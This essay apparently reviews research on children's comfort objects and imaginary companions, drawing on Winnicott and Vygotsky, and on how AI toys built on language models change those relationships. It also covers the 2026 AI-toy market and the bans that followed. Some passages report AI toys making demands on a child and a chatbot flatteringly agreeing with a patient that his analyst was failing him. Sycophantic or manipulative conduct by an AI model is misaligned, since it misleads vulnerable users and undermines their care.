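# Responsive AI companions and the developmental role of imaginary friends

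## Comfort objects, imaginary friends and AI companions

A toddler may drag a blanket from room to room, and a few years later the same child may talk to a stuffed bear or set a place at lunch for an imaginary friend. The child supplies both sides of these relationships. A girl putting her bear to bed may say in a gruff voice that the bear is afraid of the dark, then tell it in her own voice not to worry. She invents both the fear and the comfort, and the conversation ends when she loses interest.

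Toymakers now sell toy bears with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. If a child asks one of these bears whether it is afraid of the dark, it answers aloud, in words the child did not choose. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, with a talking soft toy they had named Gremmy. They tied a bow round its ear and put it in a doll's bed beside their stuffed animals, as they might have done with any toy. Days later, one of them mentioned something that Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house.

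The contrast raises two questions. The first is what changes for a child when a companion she used to speak for begins to reply. The second is how a companion that replies should behave, including what character it should have and what it should decline to do. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers a rule of thumb on the first question: "A good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy." The rule is appealing, but it doesn't explain what a child loses if the share is 50%.

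### The companions that children make

A *comfort object* is a blanket, cloth or toy to which a child has become attached. For *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, Fortuna, Baor and colleagues (2014) asked the mothers of 1,122 pairs of Israeli twins whether each child had an object that they took almost everywhere and found hard to part with. A third of the children had one, or had once had one. Of these, 38% were attached to a piece of cloth (usually a cloth nappy), 19% to a blanket and 31% to a soft doll or teddy bear, so more than half of the objects had no face. These attachments mostly begin before the age of three. Rates reach 60% in some Western samples, and are much lower in cultures where small children spend day and night close to their mothers. *Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* cites findings that over 30%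 of adolescents and young adults still use a comfort object.

Psychologists often call a comfort object, such as a blanket, a *transitional object*. The English paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott coined the term as part of his theory, for something that an infant treats as neither quite part of itself nor quite part of the outside world. *Agency, Ownership and the Potential Space* quotes his description of this as "the intermediate area of experience, between the thumb and the teddy bear". Researchers can use the plainer term "comfort object" without accepting Winnicott's account.

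An *imaginary companion* is a character that a child invents and regularly talks to or about for months. The standard definition comes from Margaret Svendsen in 1934, and *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia* (Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it. Svendsen required an invisible character with a name, whom the child mentioned to other people or played with directly for at least several months, and who had "an air of reality for the child, but no apparent objective basis". This excludes teddy bears because they are physical objects. Later researchers included toys, arguing that a doll with a personality serves much the same psychological function for a child as an invisible character. Most now recognise both the *invisible friend* and the *personified object*, a toy or other object that the child gives a lasting personality.

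Davis and colleagues asked adults to describe the companions they remembered or still had. One British participant recalled an invisible friend, an old sea captain with a white beard and a pipe. Another had a ceramic doll that wore an untidy wig and would "bite" the fingers of a careless owner. A Chinese participant wrote of a rabbit doll that always listened, and complained only that it could not respond.

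A toy bear can be a comfort object, a personified object or both, depending on what the child does with it. In *Did Children Interact With Their Personified Objects During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Yamaguchi and Moriguchi (2022) asked Japanese caregivers to rate, from 1 to 5, how their children used their personified objects. Before the pandemic, sucking the toy averaged 1.74, while speaking to it and behaving as if listening to it each averaged 4.58, which suggests that children were having two-way conversations with toys that couldn't reply.

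Having an imaginary friend is a form of *pretend play*, in which a child knowingly treats things as other than they are. In a Science Friday interview, *What Should I Do If My Child Has an Imaginary Friend?*, the developmental psychologist Tracy Gleason recalls three-year-olds who describe a companion in great detail and then stop to tell her that he is only pretend. Gleason also finds that children tend to treat invisible friends as equals, but act as the more competent partner with personified objects and look after them. This pattern may not hold everywhere, as *Prevalence of imaginary companions among Chinese children aged 4 to 6 years*, a study of 266 children, found no link between the type of companion and the type of relationship.

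Imaginary companions usually appear between the ages of three and eight. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites earlier research in which children aged three to five were split about equally between toys and invisible friends, while six- and seven-year-olds were twice as likely to have an invisible one. Gleason notes that older children also have companions but talk about them less.

### How many children have one

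Published figures range from about one child in ten to two in three. At the low end, Yamaguchi and Moriguchi cite Japanese data in which 16% of five-year-olds, 11% of six-year-olds and 7% of seven-year-olds currently had a personified object. At the high end, *From Phenomenology to Neurophysiological Understanding of Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents* reports 28% to 65% for children aged 5 to 12. Most of this spread comes from how researchers define and count, rather than from differences between children.

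The definition alone can change the reported share of children with imaginary companions by a factor of three. In *Imagining Others' Minds*, 72.2% of 90 children reported a present or past imaginary companion: 51.1% a toy and 21.1% an invisible friend. Svendsen's definition, applied strictly, would include only the 21.1%. Even that is probably a little low, because children with both kinds had to choose one. Counting past companions also raises the total, and the Japanese figures leave them out. The minimum duration required for a companion to count varies too, from one month for Yamaguchi and Moriguchi to three for Davis and colleagues.

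Results also depend on whom researchers ask, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *My Neighbor*, a researcher played with each child for a few minutes, explained that some friends are real and some imaginary, and asked whether the child had an imaginary one. The parent was then interviewed separately. The study counted a child as having an imaginary friend if either said yes, unless the mother recognised the friend as a real playmate. It accepted either answer because parents often do not know. Gleason points out that a parent can mistake a companion with an ordinary name, such as Steven, for a classmate until they ask the teacher about him. Still, in *Imagining Others’ Minds* 86% of parents confirmed their child's report.

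*Prevalence of Imaginary Companions in Children* (Moriguchi and Todo, 2018), a meta-analysis of studies of children under 12, found that the method of assessment affected prevalence. However, Yamaguchi and Moriguchi cite the same meta-analysis as showing that one aspect of the method, whether the caregiver or the child reports, had no effect.

Their own pandemic data, however, give some reason for caution about parents' reports. They surveyed 560 caregivers of children aged two to nine in September 2019 and another 560 in April 2020, when many Japanese schools had closed. The odds that a child had a personified object doubled, yet the number of children who had recently acquired one barely changed (19 before, 21 during). Older children may have gone back to toys they had given up. Or parents who were home all day may have noticed play they had been missing, in which case the figures from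 ordinary times are too low.

Culture mainly changes the kind of companion. Moriguchi and Todo found that children in Western countries were more likely than Japanese children to report invisible friends, while the total for both kinds together did not differ. One small Japanese study, *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*, shows the pattern in miniature: of 19 children, 15 had a personified object, 4 of those had an invisible friend as well, and nobody had an invisible friend alone. China looks similar. Davis and colleagues cite a sample of Chinese five- and six-year-olds in which 26.1% had personified objects and 13.9% invisible friends. Their own survey asked adults in both countries what they remembered from childhood:

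| Companion remembered from childhood | China (185 adults) | UK (106 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible friend | 8.1% | 30.2% |
| Personified object | 31.4% | 25.5% |
| None | 60.5% | 44.3% |

Here the totals do differ, contrary to the meta-analysis. The comparison is loose, because it relies on participants' memories and the Chinese participants were much younger (80% were 30 or under, against about half of the British). But the gap in invisible friends is large enough to be credible despite these weaknesses. It also means that a talking toy resembles children's existing imaginary companions more closely in some countries than in others. In Japan and China, it takes the same form as most of them, while British children more often have invisible friends, which no toy resembles in form.

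### How an AI toy produces a reply

An *AI companion* is a system that holds open-ended conversations as a persistent character, on a screen or in a toy. An *AI toy* is a physical toy that uses a language model to reply. Shah and Murphy-Reuter contrast AI toys with the *parasocial relationships* that children form with television characters, which are attachments that the character does not return. An AI toy can talk with a child but, as far as anyone can tell, does not feel affection for the child, so the term still fits.

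Several programs work in sequence, either inside the toy or, more often, on a company's computers. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes the basic version, which researchers built for a small robot called MiRo-E. Commercial toys add a filter and a memory. Suppose a child asks the bear whether it is afraid of the dark.

1. A microphone picks up the sound in the room, and a voice-detection program cuts out the stretches that contain speech.
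2. A speech-recognition program turns the speech into text. If it mishears the child, every later step works from the wrong words.
3. The toy's software assembles the text that the language model will work from: written instructions about the character, stored notes about the child, the recent conversation and the new question.
4. The language model extends this text with a reply, piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before.
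5. A filter checks the reply, and often the child's question too, for forbidden subjects. If it finds one, the software substitutes a stock answer or changes the topic.
6. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud in the character's voice.
7. The software saves the exchange, or a summary of it. The model itself retains nothing between turns. If the bear asks on Tuesday how Monday's trip to the dentist went, that is because the software kept a note and put it back in at step 3.

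The character is defined mostly by instructions written in ordinary prose. *Would you let a humanoid play storytelling with your child?* (2025) prints the instructions for a storytelling experiment with the humanoid robot iCub. They tell the model to act as iCub, invent a simple story in three steps for a child aged six to eight, and use at most 15 words at a time. Children can write such instructions themselves. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) built a system that let seven- to nine-year-olds configure talking versions of their own toys by answering questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?" The researchers point out that the instructions do not determine everything about the character. A model may add traits that nobody specified or lose ones that the child expected to last.

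Mattel's Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll from 2015, also used speech recognition, but it selected its replies from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines, as Xiao and colleagues explain. Someone at the company could read every line before the doll went on sale, so the worst it could do was play a harmless line at the wrong moment. But if a child told it about a dragon under the stairs, it would soon run out of relevant lines. A language model can generate new replies about the dragon, such as a name for it or a question about what it eats. The child is the first person to hear these replies, so adults can approve in advance only the instructions, the model and the filter that produce them.

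R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys, warns that an AI toy's recordings of a child's voice may go to the toymaker, probably to the AI company behind the model, and possibly to others after that (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

### What is on sale in late 2026

Most AI toys are plush animals or small robots. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes three popular ones: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot its maker intends for ages 5 to 10. Such toys may remember past conversations, ask about a child's day and say they "love" the child. Some cost money to keep using. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that reviews media and technology for families, found products that are presented as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month.

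Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted the toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. Straight Arrow News' *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* reports PIRG's 2025 figure of over 1,500 AI toy companies in China.

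In the United States this market is now shrinking fast, at least on the big shopping sites. The coalition wrote to Amazon and eBay on November 23, asking them to stop selling the toys. By December 3, Giella reports, Amazon had removed products from Miko, Curio (the maker of Grem), Alilo, Ropet and several other brands, although a few were still listed, as were AI companions for adults. Amazon says brands must now get approval before selling AI toys. On December 4 the advocacy group Fairplay announced that eBay was removing them too (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). Walmart told Giella it blocks children's AI toys that lack its certification.

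California and New York have gone further. California's four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion-chatbot toys for children under 16 begins on January 1, 2027. New York's lasts five years, covers toys for children 12 and under, and begins on February 22, 2027. As Giella describes them, both laws apply to manufacture and sale, so children can keep the toys they already have.

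## Theory: what a comfort object does and what a reply changes

Brookings' rule that a good toy is 90% kid needs a theory of what the child's contribution is for. Psychoanalysts who write about AI companions usually take that theory from Donald Winnicott, who presented it to the British Psycho-Analytical Society in May 1951. The published version, *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (Winnicott, 1953), draws on clinical cases and family histories and contains no experiments, so it offers a detailed hypothesis rather than a finding.

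### From illusion to disillusionment

Winnicott starts with a hungry newborn. The baby is ready for something, without knowing what, and at about that moment the mother offers her breast. If she does this reliably, the baby gets the impression of having created the breast by needing it. Winnicott calls this impression *illusion* and thinks it necessary, because without it a baby cannot begin to form a relationship with anything outside itself. (By "breast" he means the whole business of looking after a baby, and a footnote allows that a bottle will do.)

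But a mother who kept this up indefinitely would do harm. Winnicott writes that "exact adaptation resembles magic", and that an object that behaves perfectly is no better than a hallucination. A "good enough" mother therefore adapts less and less closely as her baby gets better at waiting. The baby learns that frustration ends, and starts to remember and imagine while it waits. These small failures to adapt make the mother real to the baby, someone it can hate as well as love. Winnicott calls this *disillusionment*, and says that weaning can't succeed without it.

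The blanket belongs to the period in between. The baby did not make it, but chose this corner of it, gave it a use and perhaps later a name. Winnicott therefore argues that, for the baby, the blanket lies in a third area of experience, to which the inner and outer worlds both contribute. He describes this area as a resting place from the lifelong work of keeping those two worlds apart. Adults protect it by not asking the baby, or expecting the baby to decide, "Did you conceive of this or was it presented to you from without?"

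Winnicott's main example is a pair of brothers. At five or six months, the younger adopted the end of his blanket and liked to tickle his nose with a bit of wool that stuck out. He named it "Baa". If given his Baa near bedtime, he would suck it and fall asleep within a few minutes. The elder brother had a toy rabbit from the age of one until he was five or six, but Winnicott does not count it as a transitional object. The rabbit comforted the boy but never became more important to him than his mother, as a true transitional object would have.

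A comfort object slowly loses its meaning as a healthy child's interest spreads to play and, much later, to art, religion and science. The child does not mourn the object or entirely forget it. Winnicott met an eleven-year-old, Angus, who had given away a purple rabbit because it was "naughty". Angus said of the rabbit, "It still visits me," although he had an ordinary grasp of reality for his age.

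The first comfort objects appear at about four to twelve months, well before a child can hold a conversation with a toy, and Winnicott warns that he does not mean exactly the teddy bear. Applying his theory to a five-year-old with a talking bear therefore stretches it. He offers some support for doing so when he writes that the third area is continuous with the play of a small child who is "lost" in a game, and that some children go on needing the original object at bedtime or when they are lonely.

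### The seven qualities, with and without a reply

Winnicott lists seven special qualities of the infant's relationship with a transitional object. Two decades ago, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was asking whether a machine could be such an object. *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* (Turkle, 2004) contrasts the doll or teddy bear, which stays passive while the child projects meanings onto it, with robotic toys that come already animated. A child once had to imagine that her doll wanted a hug, whereas a digital doll says "Hug me!" Spichak (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, gives the example of a current AI toy that, when a child told it it was time to go to sleep, replied that it did not sleep.

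The first column of the table paraphrases Winnicott. The other columns are inferences from his text, except where a cell names a source.

| Winnicott's quality | A silent bear | An answering bear | Could design preserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infant assumes rights over it, though never with total control | The child decides where it goes, who it is and what it says | The maker controls the software, and the toy can make demands: Shah and Murphy-Reuter's Gremmy told a boy to find a charger | Partly. The child can have the off switch and choose the name, but the maker keeps control of the model |
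| The infant cuddles it, loves it excitedly and mutilates it | It can lose an ear and still be the bear | Electronics limit rough handling, and the toy may remark on it | Largely, with soft materials, sturdy parts and no remarks |
| It must never change unless the infant changes it | It wears out through the child's use. Winnicott notes that even washing can destroy its meaning | It says new things at every turn, and a software update can alter its character overnight | Partly. In Xiao and colleagues' system children set the character and can revise it, but a model writes the replies |
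| It must survive love, hate and aggression | It is the same bear the next morning | It may protest, lecture the child or lose its connection | Mostly. A maker can rule out protests and lectures, but may still shut the service down |
| It must seem to have warmth, movement, texture or some life of its own | It has fur, and the child imagines the rest | It has a voice, and Turkle would say it comes already animated | Easily. The difficulty is leaving the child something to imagine |
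| For the infant, it comes neither from outside nor from inside | The child supplies its words, and nobody asks where they came from | The child can hear that the words are not hers, and the toy may break the game, as Spichak's did | Doubtful. A toy can play along with a bedtime game, but its words still come from outside |
| It gradually loses its meaning, and the child does not mourn it | It stays on the shelf and does nothing to win the child back | It can greet the child by name and suggest another game, or vanish when a company closes | Possibly, if it never invites the child back. Makers who charge for continued use have a reason to do the opposite |

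The third quality is more complicated, because a silent bear's body stays fixed while the child can change its character, making it brave on Monday and frightened on Tuesday. Xiao and colleagues' system keeps some of this, since a photograph of the familiar toy stays on the screen beside the conversation and the child can go back and edit the toy's personality and limits. But editing settings is slower and more deliberate than speaking for the bear, and between edits the toy still says things she did not choose.

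The sixth quality shows a conflict between two things adults might want a talking toy to do, staying inside the game and answering sincere questions. Winnicott's parents say nothing about where the object comes from, and a toy that stayed inside every game would follow their example. Yet a five-year-old may sincerely want to know whether the bear loves her. Spichak describes a child of that age who told a toy "I love you" and received a reminder to keep to the guidelines. The reply was useless both as play and as an explanation. A silent bear avoids the conflict because a child with a sincere question has to ask an adult.

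### Surviving an attack

Winnicott (1969), in *The Use of an Object*, expands on the fourth quality by distinguishing *relating* to an object from *using* it. A person can relate to an object that consists largely of her own projections, but to use an object she has to accept that it exists independently of her. He illustrates this with two babies at the breast, one feeding on itself, in the form of projections, and the other feeding on milk.

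His account of how a child moves from relating to an object to using it is strange, and he says he finds part of it difficult. The child attacks the object, at least in fantasy, and finds that it is still there. Its survival puts it outside her control, and only something outside her control can give her what she did not already have. By survival he mainly means that the object does "not retaliate". He is thinking of babies who bite their mothers and patients who attack their analysts, and he remarks that a mother can very easily react moralistically when her baby bites.

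If a girl throws her bear at the wall and shouts that she hates it, a silent bear survives, in Winnicott's sense, by lying where it fell. An answering bear might tell her that she hurt its feelings, which looks like retaliation, or that we use kind words, which is close to the moralistic mother. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s, was worse by this standard because it died if its owner neglected it.

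A bear that agreed with everything would have a fault of its own on this theory, because something that always gives way never shows the child that it lies outside her control. *Sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, would then be a developmental problem as well as an irritation. This is an inference, but a clinical report, Qiao's *The Inner Negotiator*, comes close to it. Qiao describes a patient with severe early trauma who used ChatGPT heavily between sessions but distrusted its reassurance. Qiao's explanation is that the chatbot's approval "hasn't survived anything", while the analyst had seen the patient at his worst and stayed.

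### Being left alone

Winnicott's idea about solitude is easier to apply. His 1958 essay, collected in *The maturational processes and the facilitating environment* (Winnicott, 1965), argues that children learn to be alone by being alone while someone else is there. The mother is nearby and reliable, and she wants nothing from the baby. The baby can then spend time without reacting to anything or pursuing a goal, until it has an impulse that feels like its own. Without enough of this, Winnicott fears, a person builds "a false life built on reactions to external stimuli".

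The presence does not always have to be a person. Winnicott says that a cot, a pram or the general atmosphere of the room can stand in for the mother for a time. It seems plausible that a silent bear could too. A bear that replies is less suited to this role if it fills a pause by asking about the child's day, because she then has something to react to. A toy that spoke only when she spoke to it would do better, although she would still know that it might answer.

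### The stick and the horse

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky was interested in toys for their part in how children learn to think, and said little about comfort. In a 1933 lecture, *Play and Its Role in the Mental Development of the Child*, he argued that very young children cannot separate what a word means from what they see. His example was a two-year-old who is asked to repeat "Tanya is standing up" while Tanya is sitting in front of him, and says instead that Tanya is sitting down.

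Pretending starts to break this link. A child who gallops about on a stick has moved the meaning "horse" from real horses to the stick, and she acts on that meaning rather than on what she sees. Vygotsky called the stick a *pivot*. She cannot yet think about a horse with nothing in her hand, so she uses the stick to hold the meaning in place. A pivot has to allow the right action, in this case riding, which is why a stick can be a horse but a postcard cannot. In time she manages without the pivot, and Vygotsky regarded this as a step towards abstract thought.

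A useful pivot has little meaning of its own. A plain toy bear can be a hospital patient in the morning and a shopkeeper after lunch. An AI bear has a character written into its instructions, so it may keep acting as a friendly forest bear when the child needs a shopkeeper. Spichak's bedtime example looks like a failure of this kind. The child had made the toy into someone who was due to go to sleep, and its reply reminded her that it was a machine.

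Vygotsky's theory is more compatible with a talking toy than Winnicott's is. He thought that every imaginary situation has rules, so a child who plays at being a mother must do what mothers do. He also thought that children can do things with a more capable partner that they can't yet do alone. A toy that accepted the part of shopkeeper and asked for the money would be following the child's rules, much as an older sister might. On this reading, the child must be the one who decides what the toy is, and a toy that speaks can still allow that. Vygotsky died in 1934, so applying his theory to AI is an inference, though he was at least writing about children aged three and over, the age group makers sell these toys for.

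### Does the object work because it is inert?

Psychoanalysts disagree on whether an AI system can be a transitional object. A paper from a working group of the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA, 2025) suggests the phrase "a transitional object or fetish". The two terms have very different meanings. Winnicott reserved *fetish* for an object that a person needs because of a delusion, and he objected when a colleague, Wulff, applied the word to the blankets of healthy infants.

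Some people think that a reply ruins a comfort object. Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready* reports the views of Zak Stein, who researches psychological harm from AI. Stein points out that a teddy bear never talks back, simulates emotions or adapts its personality to keep a child engaged. He argues that a child knows the bear is a tool for soothing herself while her mother is away, and that any healthy child would choose her mother over the bear.

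The contrast is fair, but the account of the bear is not Winnicott's. In his account, the infant does not know the object as a tool, because nobody has settled what it is. He held that a true transitional object is more important to the infant than the mother is, and he required it to show some apparent life. His text supports a narrower claim, that the object must leave the child room to feel that she made it.

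Turkle (2006) writes in *Diary* that with toys that respond, "projection gives way to engagement". One of her examples is a five-year-old who thought her Furby, an owl-like robot, was alive "because it might want to hug me". A Furby cannot hug anyone, so this child was still projecting a good deal. Angus had credited an ordinary toy rabbit with naughtiness and visits. Children evidently attribute life to both kinds of toy, but responsive toys also give them evidence for it, and a language model gives far more than a Furby could.

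Pizarro Bravo and Leão Miranda, in *From Mnemosyne to the Synthetic Dead Mother?*, are the most pessimistic. They borrow the psychoanalyst André Green's idea of the "dead mother", a mother who is physically present but so depressed that her child can neither reach her nor separate from her. They argue that a chatbot is "dead but not lifeless" in that it feels nothing yet always responds, and that because it is never absent, its user never practises separation. They worry particularly about very young children, but they offer the idea as a metaphor and acknowledge that long-term evidence on children is sparse. The American Psychoanalytic Association's essay *The Machine That Does Not Dream* raises the related fear that AI may erode the space between self and other in which play and thinking become possible.

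Writers on the other side hold that an object which replies extends Winnicott's idea. Ezra and Mishali, in a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, propose a "Dynamic Transitional Object". They argue that people grow intellectually by using AI only if they turn its material into thoughts of their own, which they call *metabolization*, while others only learn to put on a convincing performance. They add that AI's design tempts users to skip this work, but they think the outcome depends on the user's stance rather than on the technology. *Between echo and presence* (Schimmenti and Costanzo, 2026) suggests that emotional chatbots can be provisional companions with which people reflect on themselves, play with symbols and rehearse relationships, but it also warns of dependence and of replies that misjudge the user's feelings. *Fear and Prompting*, which is about psychotherapy, uses Winnicott to argue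 for a less fearful view of AI, as something neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the person.

All three works are written with adults in mind, or at least people who can examine their own reactions, and the favourable cases depend on that ability. Qiao's patient wrote careful instructions for ChatGPT and relied on it most during the analyst's holidays. He then noticed that when the voice interface misheard him, it still gave a confident, sympathetic answer to something he had not said, and he felt "hollowed out". Qiao interprets this as Winnicott's disillusionment. The patient's use later fell sharply, much as a child outgrows a comfort blanket.

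A second patient, at an early stage of treatment, used AI to confirm that the analyst was failing him, and the AI agreed. Qiao attributes the difference to the first patient's capacity to observe himself, which years of analysis had built up. Two patients are too few to establish that, and Qiao concedes that the favourable reading may be too optimistic. But if the explanation is even roughly correct, there is less reason for optimism about a four-year-old, who has had no such training and may not notice when a sympathetic answer is to the wrong question.

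A therapist who commented on Stein's argument traced the problem to the care around the child rather than to the toy. A child with a teddy bear still lives among people who look after her, the therapist wrote, while AI companions often replace that care. This agrees with a point in Winnicott's work that both sides tend to neglect. He held that the object has meaning for an infant only while the infant's care is good enough, and that it loses that meaning if the care fails for long. The same talking bear might therefore do little harm in one home and a good deal in another, depending on the care the child receives.

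### Comfort objects are not universal

Comfort objects are not universal, although Winnicott calls transitional phenomena "healthy and universal". Most of the twins in Fortuna and colleagues' study never had a comfort object. Renata and Eugenio Gaddini (1970), in *Transitional Objects and the Process of Individuation*, compared three groups of children in and around Rome. About 5% of the rural children had one, against 31% of the city children and 62% of children from foreign families living there. Hong and Townes (1976), in *Infants' Attachment to Inanimate Objects*, found rates of about 54% among American infants, 34% among Korean infants in the United States and 18% among infants in Korea.

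In the Korean comparison, infants of Korean background growing up in America had a rate of attachment to comfort objects between those of the other two groups, which suggests that child-rearing practice is responsible for the differences. A baby who falls asleep against its mother has less need for a comfort object, and Hong and Townes connected the differences with physical contact between mother and baby, especially as the baby fell asleep.

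Winnicott could reply that his transitional *phenomena* include babbling, a tune or a mannerism at bedtime, and that sometimes there is no transitional object "except the mother herself". The 1958 reprint of *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* tabulates seven children from the brothers' family, and even they varied widely. One girl had only her thumb, and one boy had a collection of soft objects that he sorted by colour and size. But if a tune, a thumb or the mother can all fill the role, it becomes hard to describe a child whose development would count against the claim that the role is universal.

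A weaker version of the theory survives the objection. Some children, particularly those who sleep apart from their mothers, use an object to get through the separation, and for them Winnicott's list may describe well what makes the object work. Most of the rural Italian children evidently grew up without one, so the theory can't support the claim that a child who has a talking bear instead of a silent one has missed a necessary stage of development. Any argument has to be about particular children and what they use the toy for. A talking bear that replaces the blanket a three-year-old needs to fall asleep is more serious than one that joins a shelf of other toys. If the link with sleeping arrangements is real, the first situation should also be more common where small children sleep alone.

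## Interviews and correlational studies of children with imaginary friends

Winnicott and Vygotsky theorized about what children gain by bringing objects to life, but neither compared children who did this with children who did not. Developmental psychologists have since made that comparison for imaginary companions. Their interviews show what the relationship is like when a child supplies both sides of it. They also provide some evidence, weaker than popular accounts suggest, on whether supplying both sides helps the child develop.

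### How the studies work

Many of the studies use the same short script to ask whether a child has a pretend friend. Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993) adapted it from earlier work for *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*. A child who says yes answers questions about the friend's name, age, hair and clothes. Later versions also ask where the friend sleeps and what the child dislikes about it.

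Taylor and colleagues then gave each child a toy telephone and suggested inviting the friend to the laboratory. The twelve four-year-olds with companions readily did. One companion arrived with an imaginary father, who took the chair, so the companion had to sit on the child's lap. Another needed about eight minutes to travel across town. Fifteen children without companions had to phone a real friend instead, and many reported that nobody answered or that the friend was too busy. Over about seven months, the children's descriptions of imaginary friends were as stable as their descriptions of real ones.

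A child might invent a friend on the spot to please the interviewer, so researchers also ask parents, but parents miss many imaginary friends. For *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014) interviewed 159 five-year-olds, of whom 68 described a companion. Mothers confirmed only half of these. The researchers accepted the rest because the children gave detailed, convincing accounts, often explaining that the friend was a secret. The confirmed companions had lasted 25 months on average, so the children had not made them up for the interview. Counting only these companions gave the same pattern of results.

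The researchers then compare these children with others of the same age who have no imaginary friend, usually adjusting for vocabulary and sometimes for the family's social class. The adjustment helps, but children choose whether to invent a friend, and those who do may have differed from the others beforehand.

### What children say their companions are for

Taylor and Mottweiler (2008) conclude in *Imaginary Companions*, from interviews with hundreds of children and adults, that children invent companions mostly for fun and less often because of distress. Tracy Gleason suggests in the Science Friday interview that children also like being the expert, since a three-year-old knows more about her imaginary friend than any adult does and isn't an expert on anything else.

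Imaginary friends also provide company, especially for children who are often alone. For *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, Yazdi Panah, Zareei Mahmoodabadi and Dehghani (2023) interviewed 34 children aged six to nine in Mashhad, Iran, all of whom had an imaginary companion and no siblings. One six-year-old girl said that her mother would not give her a sibling yet, so at four she had found herself a friend, who had become like a sister. Loneliness was bound to feature heavily because none of the children had siblings. However, research cited by Davis and colleagues suggests that children do not generally invent companions to make up for a lack of real friends.

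Some of the children in Mashhad used their companions for comfort. One boy's imaginary friend, Reza, first appeared after a frightening accident on a bridge, and a seven-year-old girl talked to hers in her room while her parents argued. An eight-year-old boy told his companion secrets because he thought a friend nobody else could see couldn't pass them on. In Britain, the educational psychologist Karen Majors interviewed six-year-old Luke, who had invented a friendly duck during a stage of disliking swimming lessons (Defries, 2007, *Imaginary friends help young children to thrive*).

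Children also practise with their companions. *Fantastical Play and Imaginary Companions* cites research in which children used them to rehearse making up with a real friend. A seven-year-old in Mashhad played teacher and taught her companion the day's lessons. Gleason says that most children try once to blame their companion for a mess, and advises parents to reply that imaginary people can't clean up real messes.

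These accounts are good evidence of what children want from a companion but weaker evidence that having one helps, since Luke might have got used to swimming even without the duck.

### Companions who refuse

A child who complains about an imaginary friend can sound as if she believes in it. Taylor and Mottweiler searched their interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends for signs of such confusion. One girl seemed to think her friend was real, and two other children were a little unclear. The remaining 83 showed no confusion, and in about 40% of interviews the child volunteered that the friend was pretend. The search could have missed a confused child who said nothing odd. But in their smaller study of four-year-olds, Taylor and colleagues also found that children with companions could tell fantasy from reality as well as other children could.

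Imaginary friends can be disobedient even when children know they are pretend. One child told Taylor and Mottweiler, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Other companions talk too loudly, refuse to share or come and go as they please. An eight-year-old boy in Mashhad complained that his imaginary friend nagged him, and a girl of the same age had imaginary friends who frightened her at night with snakes and spiders.

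*The Illusion of Independent Agency* (Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi, 2003) describes a man who had two invisible friends between the ages of three and five. Hood was an ordinary playmate, much like the boy himself. Bing was cleverer and funnier, and often too busy to play. The man mainly remembered talking to Hood about what Bing was doing that day and whether he would turn up.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that practice explains how an imaginary friend can refuse the child who is making him up. A child who imagines the same friend day after day may stop noticing that she is composing his lines, much as an experienced driver stops noticing the gear changes that a learner has to think about. The lines simply occur to her, and they seem to come from him.

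The researchers looked for this illusion in 50 adult fiction writers, who can describe their experience better than a four-year-old can. Of these, 92% said their characters had at least sometimes seemed to think, speak or act independently. Published writers reported the illusion more often and in more detail. It may develop with practice, or people prone to it may write better fiction and so get published. The study did not test children, so the case for extending the explanation to them depends on how closely the writers' reports resemble children's.

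Not every child wants an independent companion. Taylor and colleagues note that some enjoy having one they can order about. A nine-year-old boy in Mashhad said that he had made his companions himself and that he locked them in the toy basket if they bothered him. A girl of the same age had less control over hers and worried that they might never come back.

Difficult imaginary companions do not seem to be especially good for children. *The bully in my mind*, a study of 107 children aged three to eight, found that children who had negative relationships with their friends, real or imaginary, scored lower on social competence. This contradicted the study's initial idea that any imaginary companion would help, because even a hostile one gives a child practice in taking another point of view. The cause could run either way, since a child who finds friendship hard may well imagine difficult friends.

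Imaginary friends argue and stay away, which complicates the common contrast between an imaginary friend that does whatever the child wants and a talking toy with a will of its own. But the child makes up both the imaginary friend's objection and her answer to it. For Bing to be too busy, the boy had to think of Bing as someone with better things to do. If an AI bear says that it would rather not play shops, the child has to deal with the refusal, but she has not had to imagine why a bear might refuse. A sycophantic bear would also put up less resistance than Bing did.

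### Friends to play with and toys to look after

The evidence that children treat invisible friends as equals and look after personified objects comes partly from mothers. Gleason and colleagues (2000) interviewed the mothers of 78 children for *Imaginary companions of preschool children*. According to the mothers' answers, invisible friends and personified objects differed in how stable they were, how constantly they were present and how the child got on with them. Relationships with invisible friends were mostly sociable.

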